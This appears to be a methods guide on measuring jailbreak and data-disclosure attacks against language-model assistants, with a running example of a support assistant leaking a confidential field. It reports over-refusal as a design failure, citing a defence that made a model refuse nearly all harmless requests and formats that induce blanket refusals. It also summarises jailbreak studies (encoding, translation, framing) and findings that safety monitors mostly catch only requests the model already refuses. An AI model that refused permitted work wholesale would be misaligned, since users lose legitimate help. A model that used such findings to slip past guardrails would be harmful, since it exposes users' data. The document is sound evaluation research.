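The guardrail's share describes who refused, which differs from how much harm the guardrail prevented. The model might have refused a blocked request anyway. When WildGuard received plain harmful text, its share was 100% with both models, but its effect on attack success depended on the model:

| Model and form of request | Guardrail's share | Attack success without guardrail | Attack success with guardrail |
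|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, text | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| Pixtral, text | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| InternVL3, image | 0% | 8% | 7% |
| Pixtral, image | 0% | 60% | 59% |

InternVL3 refuses most of these requests without a guardrail, so even a perfect one could lower attack success by only 5 points for text. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, chose a weakly refusing model as their main target for a similar reason. They wanted to measure whether different defences fail together, which they could not do if the defences hardly ever failed.

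Block counts also overstated the benefit of blocking encoded requests. In one condition with InternVL3, WildGuard blocked 28 of 100 requests, but attack success fell only from 57% to 48%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, compared how often monitors catch requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers. Gemma 4 31B answered 340 of 647 indirectly worded harmful requests at least once in eight attempts. Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the requests that Gemma always refused and only 4% of those it answered. All seven monitors caught refused requests more often than answered ones. Karne therefore recommends reporting how many requests a guardrail catches among those the model would answer.

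A defence can also lower attack success by making the system refuse nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues tested SAGE, an instruction that tells the model to check each request for harm before answering. With an unrelated image attached to each request, SAGE kept attack success on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at 1% or less, but the model also refused all 100 plain harmless requests. With SAGE and no image, it refused 91 of the 100, so most of those refusals did not depend on the image. The image also induced refusals without SAGE, raising the refusal rate for harmless requests from 11% to 78% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 3% to 63% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Refusals induced by format therefore also occur outside small open models.

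Training a guardrail to spot attacks can also make it flag more harmless prompts. *Reflect-Guard* (2026) cut the number of harmful prompts that a guardrail missed from 291 to 103, but the number of harmless prompts it flagged rose from 34 to 142. All 108 additional false alarms were on prompts that looked like attacks, for example because they used role-play or fiction.

WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 encoded harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues did not test encoded harmless requests, so it is unclear whether WildGuard recognised the harm or reacted to the encoding.

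## Designs that keep the result interpretable

The company with the support assistant can avoid most of these problems if it measures the baseline before designing the rest of its study. It will find little official guidance on how to do this. The best-practice document on automated evaluations from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results.

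### The question and the target

The company first writes down its question: by how many percentage points does the attack raise the chance that the assistant reveals the confidential field in a single conversation, averaged over support conversations that involve the customer's record? The main measure is therefore the difference between the two arms, both arms get one attempt, and the result applies only to this kind of conversation. It doesn't measure how often disclosure happens in use.

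The company also has to specify the assistant it is testing, including the model version, the system message (the developer's standing instructions), the tools and the sampling settings. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B under several setups that a careful researcher might choose. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% with a system message and was 47% without one. If the two arms of a study differed in a detail like this, the resulting gap could be mistaken for lift.

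Finally, the company decides on the smallest rise that would change its plans. Suppose it would delay the launch if the attack added 10 points or more. That number determines how much headroom and how many scenarios the study needs, so the company must choose it before seeing any results.

Writing the plan down also separates tests planned in advance from those added later. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), a study of whether models reject flawed engineering problems, fixed 28 comparisons in writing before collecting its main data and labelled the other 12 exploratory.

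### A pilot of the baseline

The company then pilots 40 scenarios, running each five times without the attack. The repeated runs show whether a 30% disclosure rate comes from a few scenarios that always leak or from many that sometimes do. The company leaves the attack out so that nobody can adjust the scenarios until the attack looks strong. It also excludes these 40 scenarios from the main study because it will use them to decide on the design.

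A small pilot's result can look more certain than it is when the rate is near 0% or 100%. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate p from n trials is 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n], which is zero if every trial gives the same result. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead. If all 40 scenarios led to disclosure every time, the Wilson interval for the share of such scenarios would run from 91% to 100%, so there could still be about 9 points of headroom. The usual method can also overstate certainty when results are mixed. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

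**If the baseline is near 100%**, the company can't answer its question with this setup. No attack can add 10 points to a baseline above 90%, and even at 85% only a nearly perfect attack could. The company should read a sample of the disclosures and repair any faults in the scenarios, the judge or the control, such as a field that is too easy to guess.

People may disagree about whether a scenario is faulty, so the company needs a written rule for who may see the field. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities against the policy they were meant to violate. Answering one of the requests would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

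If the disclosures are real, they are an important finding, and the company should report that the leaky version reveals the field in 90% of runs with no attacker present. It can still test the attack on a stricter configuration, but that is a different target and should have its own name. A 25-point increase on the strict version does not mean that the attack adds 25 points to the leaky one, where the rate can rise by at most 10 points.

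The kind of strictness also affects what a failed attack shows. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) distinguishes defences that only warn the model about a secret from those that remove the secret before the model reads its input. If the company removed the field, the assistant could reveal its contents only by guessing. A failed attack would then show that the filter works, but not test whether the assistant can keep a secret. To test that, the company should leave the field in place and tighten the instructions.

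A study that uses a pilot to choose the strictest set of instructions has to measure that set's baseline again in the main study. Suppose the pilot tries five sets for 40 runs each, and all five have a true disclosure rate of 30%. The lowest of the five observed rates will average about 22% by chance. Comparing the attack arm with that pilot rate would make a useless attack appear to raise disclosure by about 8 percentage points.

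**If the baseline is near zero**, the rate has plenty of room to rise, but the company has to choose between a probe and a larger study of the rate. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1.5% would take about 1,550 runs per arm, by the sample-size formula for separate arms. With 200 runs per arm, the company could expect one disclosure without the attack and three with it.

The company has to choose between a rate study and a probe before the main runs, because the attack must stay fixed during a rate study but can change during a probe. If the company starts a rate study, sees no disclosures and begins improving the attack, it can report any later success as proof that disclosure is possible but can't add it to the rate. It could also do both with separate budgets. Either way, it needs to confirm that the attack reached the model and include harmless requests in the same format to detect blanket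 refusal.

The middling version's pilot gives a baseline of 30%. That leaves 70 points of headroom, and the rest of the study uses this version.

### Keeping only the requests that the model refused

Many researchers run each request once without the attack and drop those that already succeed. In *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*, for example, Neyroud and Corley (2026) found that the model refused 93.65% of their unaltered requests, and they tested their attacks on 50 of the refused ones. Dropping the others is reasonable because an attack can't improve on a request that already succeeds, but when answers vary from run to run, this selection makes the attack look more effective than it is.

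Suppose 50 requests each have a 50% chance of success on any run and another 50 have no chance. One baseline run produces about 25 successes. The researchers drop those requests and keep the other 75, all with a recorded baseline of zero. But about 25 of the 75 still have a 50% chance of success, so a second run without any attack would produce about 12.5 successes, or 17%. An attack that does nothing would get the same result, and a reader would mistake this for a 17-point increase in the success rate.

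In general, if the requests have an average success rate of m and the variance of their individual rates is v, the expected false lift is:

false lift = m − v ÷ (1 − m)

Here m is 0.25 and v is 0.0625, which gives 0.167. The false lift is zero when each request always gives the same result, and it reaches its maximum, m, when all requests have the same chance of success. A model that refuses 94% of requests can therefore produce a false lift of at most about 6 points in a single attempt. Extra attempts increase the false lift. In the example with 75 requests, five attempts at each would succeed at least once on about 32% of them without any attack.

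Requiring several refusals before keeping a request reduces the problem but doesn't remove it:

| Baseline refusals required | Requests kept, on average | Success rate when rerun without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 62.5 | 10.0% |
| 3 | 56.3 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 51.6 | 1.5% |

Requests with a small chance of success are harder to remove this way, because one that succeeds 2% of the time has a 90% chance of being refused five times in a row.

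The remedy is to select requests using one set of runs and then measure both arms on fresh runs. In the example, the baseline and the useless attack would then both score about 17%, and the lift would average zero. This requires one additional baseline run per selected request.

Fresh runs remove the false lift, but the result still applies only to the selected requests. Suppose an attack raises the first 50 of 100 requests from a 50% chance of success to 100% and has no effect on the other 50. Its lift is 25 points over the full set but only 17 points over the 75 selected requests, because selection removed half of the requests on which it works. Suppose a second attack has no effect on the first 50 and raises the others from zero to 40%. Its lift is 20 points over the full set and 27 over the selected requests. Selection can therefore make an attack look weaker or stronger, and here it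 reverses the ranking of the two.

Selecting cases by outcome also means that each model is tested on a different set. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) kept only cases in which the original request failed and the jailbreak succeeded. This left 1,018 cases for a Llama model and 1,504 for Gemma 2, with an uneven mix of attack types. This selection suits a study of why jailbreaks succeed, but it would be a poor basis for comparing how often they succeed on the two models. Requiring the original request to fail would remove all but the most refusal-prone requests for a model that complies easily, but almost none for a cautious model.

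Researchers who select requests should say how many they dropped and why. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations that used as few as 40 or 50 requests from larger sets, often with little or no explanation of how the researchers had chosen them. The company doesn't need to select requests because its middling version has enough headroom, so it keeps every scenario and its result covers all of them.

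### Outcomes that still vary near the ceiling

If the company can't lower the baseline without changing the target it cares about, it can look for an outcome with more room to vary than whether any disclosure occurred.

One option is to measure the share of protected information that the assistant reveals. Suppose a record has five confidential fields, and the assistant reveals at least one in 98% of baseline runs and 99% of attack runs, a lift of one percentage point. But if the average number of fields revealed rises from 1.5 to 4, the attack exposes far more of each record.

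The average number of fields disclosed per run should include runs with no disclosure. Suppose an assistant reveals four fields in half of the scenarios and none in the rest, and an attack makes it reveal one field in each previously safe scenario. The average among runs with a disclosure falls from 4 to 2.5, so the attack appears to make leaks less serious. The average over all runs rises from 2 to 2.5.

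The company can also measure the number of turns before the first disclosure. Suppose the assistant has a 26% chance of disclosing on each turn without the attack and a 60% chance with it. After ten turns, the rates are 95% and almost 100%, a lift of 5 points. After one turn, they are 26% and 60%, a lift of 34 points. The company can plot the share of conversations with a disclosure by each turn, keeping those that end without one in the total. Dropping them would make the assistant look quicker to disclose than it is. The company can also plot this share against tokens used or money spent, as long as both arms have the same limit.

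The test's stopping rule determines which of these outcomes the company can use. Stopping a conversation at the first disclosure doesn't affect the count of turns before that disclosure, but it cuts short the count of disclosed fields, as in the SwarmLeak group chats. To measure both, the company should record the turn of the first disclosure and run every conversation to the same length.

If the attacker wants instructions rather than a secret, the company can score how useful the answer is. Nguyen and colleagues set out the published StrongREJECT formula, in which a judge rates an answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is:

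score = (specificity + convincingness − 2) ÷ 8, or zero if the model refuses

If a score above 0.5 counts as a success, a test in which every baseline answer scored 0.625 and every answer under attack scored 1 would have a success rate of 100% in both arms, even though their average scores would differ by 0.375.

Scores like these can also reveal a false ceiling. In the same study, when judged by a search for refusal phrases, an attack that translates requests into less common languages succeeded on all 50 requests to Vicuna. Nguyen and colleagues read the final responses and found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English. Under the StrongREJECT criteria, 6% of requests counted as successes.

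A graded outcome can also have a ceiling, and a rise from 0.5 to 0.75 doesn't necessarily add as much harm as a rise from 0.75 to 1. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting compliance, severity and cost separately. The company should choose its main outcome after the pilot and before the attack arm starts.

### Pairing the two arms

The company runs every scenario in both arms and calculates the difference between the arms for each scenario. Alpay and Alpay also pair each attack run with a harmless run that has the same task and permissions.

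Pairing helps because some scenarios are more prone to disclosure than others in both arms, and subtraction removes much of that variation. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of scenarios needed with one run per arm:

scenarios needed = 7.85 × V ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

V = p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁) − 2 × correlation × √[p₀(1 − p₀) × p₁(1 − p₁)]

The correlation measures how strongly a disclosure in one arm predicts a disclosure in the other for the same scenario. If it is zero, the formula is the same as for separate arms, and detecting a rise from 30% to 40% takes about 350 scenarios. In 40 comparisons of two models that answered the same questions, Kotawala found that pairing typically cut the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15. Results for an attack and its baseline might be more strongly or more weakly correlated than results for two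 models, so the company should estimate the correlation from its own pilot.

Suppose the repeated baseline runs show a correlation of 0.36 between two runs of the same scenario. The correlation between the arms would be lower if the attack works better on some scenarios than on others, so the company plans for 0.25. V is then about 0.34, and the study needs about 267 scenarios.

Kotawala also warns about the common shortcut of taking the sample size per arm from a standard calculator and multiplying it by one minus the correlation. For rates of 60% and 65% with a correlation of 0.3, three widely used methods give 515 questions this way, but the correct number is 1,028.

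The company should publish the number of scenarios that changed in each direction as well as the two rates. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied whether models abandon their answers when a user pushes back. For one model, the overall rates under two types of pushback differed by less than one percentage point, but the paired comparison gave an odds ratio of 0.30. This can happen when few answers change. If 3 questions in 1,000 flipped only under one type and 10 only under the other, the rates would differ by 0.7 percentage points and the odds ratio would be 0.30. The effect would lean clearly in one direction but be small in absolute terms, so a reader needs both numbers.

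### Repeated runs and shared scenarios

Running each scenario only once gives unreliable results for individual scenarios, even when the overall rate is steady. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems of one type in the first run and 8 in the second, but it gave the same verdict in both runs on only 11 of the 18. The first run alone was therefore not a reliable guide to which problems the model could catch.

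With r runs per scenario in each arm, V becomes:

V = variation in lift between scenarios + (run-to-run variation ÷ r)

Suppose the true lift has a standard deviation of 20 points between scenarios, which is a variance of 0.04, and the run-to-run variation is 0.30. The pilot can't reveal the first figure, because it had no attack arm, so the company has to assume a value. The requirements for detecting a 10-point rise are then:

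| Runs per scenario in each arm | V | Scenarios needed | Total runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 267 | 267 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 150 | 300 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 79 | 395 |

Running each scenario more than once reduces the number of scenarios needed but increases the total number of runs. Scenarios take people time to write and check, so the company runs each one twice, which also lets it see how often the assistant contradicts itself. If new scenarios took no time to produce, running each one once would be the most efficient design.

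The first term in V matters only if the company wants to draw conclusions about similar, untested conversations. For these exact scenarios, enough repeated runs would remove nearly all of the uncertainty. NIST shows that the common method, which calculates error from the spread between questions, gives intervals that are too wide for a fixed set of questions but valid for the wider population of questions.

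The scenarios also resemble one another. Suppose the company writes them in groups of ten, each built on one template, such as a disputed refund. If the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the study needs about 283 scenarios instead of 150. The company uses 300 scenarios from 30 templates.

Even a tiny correlation between questions in the same group matters if the groups are large. Kotawala examined two models that were 6.6 points apart on a benchmark of 12,032 questions. If the questions had been independent, 432 would have been enough to detect the gap. But they came from 14 subjects, with about 859 in each, and the gap varied between subjects. A correlation of only 0.036 within subjects raised the number needed to 13,621, more than the whole benchmark.

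The company can account for the templates by averaging the lift within each one and calculating the interval from the 30 averages. Suppose the assistant discloses the field in 186 of 600 baseline runs (31%) and 264 of 600 attack runs (44%), a lift of 13 points. If the 30 averages give a standard error of 3.5 points, the 95% interval is about 6 to 20 points. Treating all 1,200 runs as independent would give an interval of about 8 to 18 points, which is too narrow. The attack raises disclosure in conversations like these, but the company can't yet tell whether the rise exceeds its 10-point threshold.

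The standard correction for grouped questions needs a reasonable number of groups. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small sets of grouped questions, the correction gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly was accurate. NIST recommends considering mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with the overall rate. These models often give narrower intervals but rely on more assumptions.

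### Separate results for each model

If the company tests all three versions of its assistant, it should report each one's result before combining them. In the original example, the lifts were 5, 30 and 1 points. Their average, 12, describes none of the three and hides the leaky version's lack of headroom and the refusing version's lack of disclosures.

*ASCII Attack* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a jailbreak that changes how a harmful request is framed, and gave each model the same request as a direct question for comparison. Across eleven models, a judge counted 62% of the framed requests and 42% of the direct ones as successes, a lift of 20 percentage points. But the lift was positive on only nine of the models, so the average would mislead a company that used one of the other two.

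The pairing also affects how to interpret this lift. Three versions of each framed request shared one direct question. If that question were unusually easy to refuse, it would raise the lift for all three, so the analysis should treat them as a group. The framed requests also contained extra information that the direct questions lacked. Gu and colleagues therefore attribute the lift to the framing and the information together, and say that separating their effects would require a second control.

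Judge errors can also make models appear to differ. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true success rate of 50%, with a judge that classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge tends to make false positives on one system and miss successes on the other. The company should therefore check the judge on each version as well as in each arm. Gu and colleagues scored their responses with five judges. The attack had a positive overall lift under all five, but its size varied, and at least one judge differed from the majority on 62.9% of the framed responses.

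Testing more models increases the chance of a false alarm. A simple correction for three tests is to divide the 5% threshold by three, which requires about a third more scenarios than a single test for the same statistical power. Kotawala calculates that 40 tests require roughly twice as many scenarios as one. Researchers can limit the number of tests by naming the main ones in advance. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* restricts its confirmatory claims to four models named before the study and treats the models added later as exploratory.

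More runs on the same three versions won't show how the attack would work on other assistants, because the sample for that question is still only three closely related versions.

### When the attack seems to do nothing

A lift that is not statistically distinguishable from zero doesn't show that the attack has no effect, because the test may be too small to detect one. Kotawala makes the same point about models whose scores are too close to separate. To claim that an attack makes no meaningful difference, the company has to set a margin in advance and show that the lift is below it.

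Suppose the company would ignore a lift of less than 5 points. It can claim that the lift is below 5 if the upper end of a 90% interval is below 5, which leaves a 5% chance of making the claim wrongly when the true lift is exactly 5. If the main study had found a lift of 1 point with the same standard error of 3.5, the interval would run from about −5 to 7, so the company could rule out a lift of 10 points but not one of 5. With the same variability and a true lift of zero, it would need about 890 scenarios for an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point lift, roughly three times as many as it has.

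The margin has to suit the baseline. At a baseline of 97%, no attack can add 5 points, so every attack would appear harmless. Near zero, a 5-point margin can be far too wide. The refusing version disclosed in 2 of 200 attack runs, and the confidence interval for that rate extends to 3.6%. With a 5-point margin, the company would conclude that the attack makes no meaningful difference, but 3.6% could mean thousands of disclosures in a heavily attacked service. The company should base the margin on the number of disclosures it could tolerate.

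The company should also keep every response, labelled with its scenario, arm, run and settings. Without records this detailed, Chouldechova and colleagues often couldn't correct problems in published comparisons and had to run new experiments instead.

The table shows which claim each pattern of results supports, provided the company has checked the scenarios, the judge and the control, and has given both arms the same number of attempts.

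| Baseline and attack rates | Claim that the result supports | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| High and high, such as 90% and 95% | The target discloses readily without an attack. The attack adds little here, but its strength on other targets is unknown. | Measure a graded outcome, or test a stricter configuration under its own name. |
| Low and high, such as 10% and 60% | The attack raises disclosure on this target, in scenarios like these, by an amount within the interval. | Repeat on new scenarios and other models, then remove parts of the attack to find out which ones matter. |
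| Low and low, such as 0% and 1% | Disclosure is possible if a person has confirmed a case. The rate under this attack is probably below the upper end of its interval, but a stronger attack might do better. | Run a larger rate study or an adaptive probe, and send harmless requests in the same format. |
| High and lower, such as 80% and 50% | The attack reduces disclosure on average, though it may still cause it in some scenarios. | Confirm that the attack reached the model, repeat both arms, count changes in each direction, and check whether the format causes refusals. |
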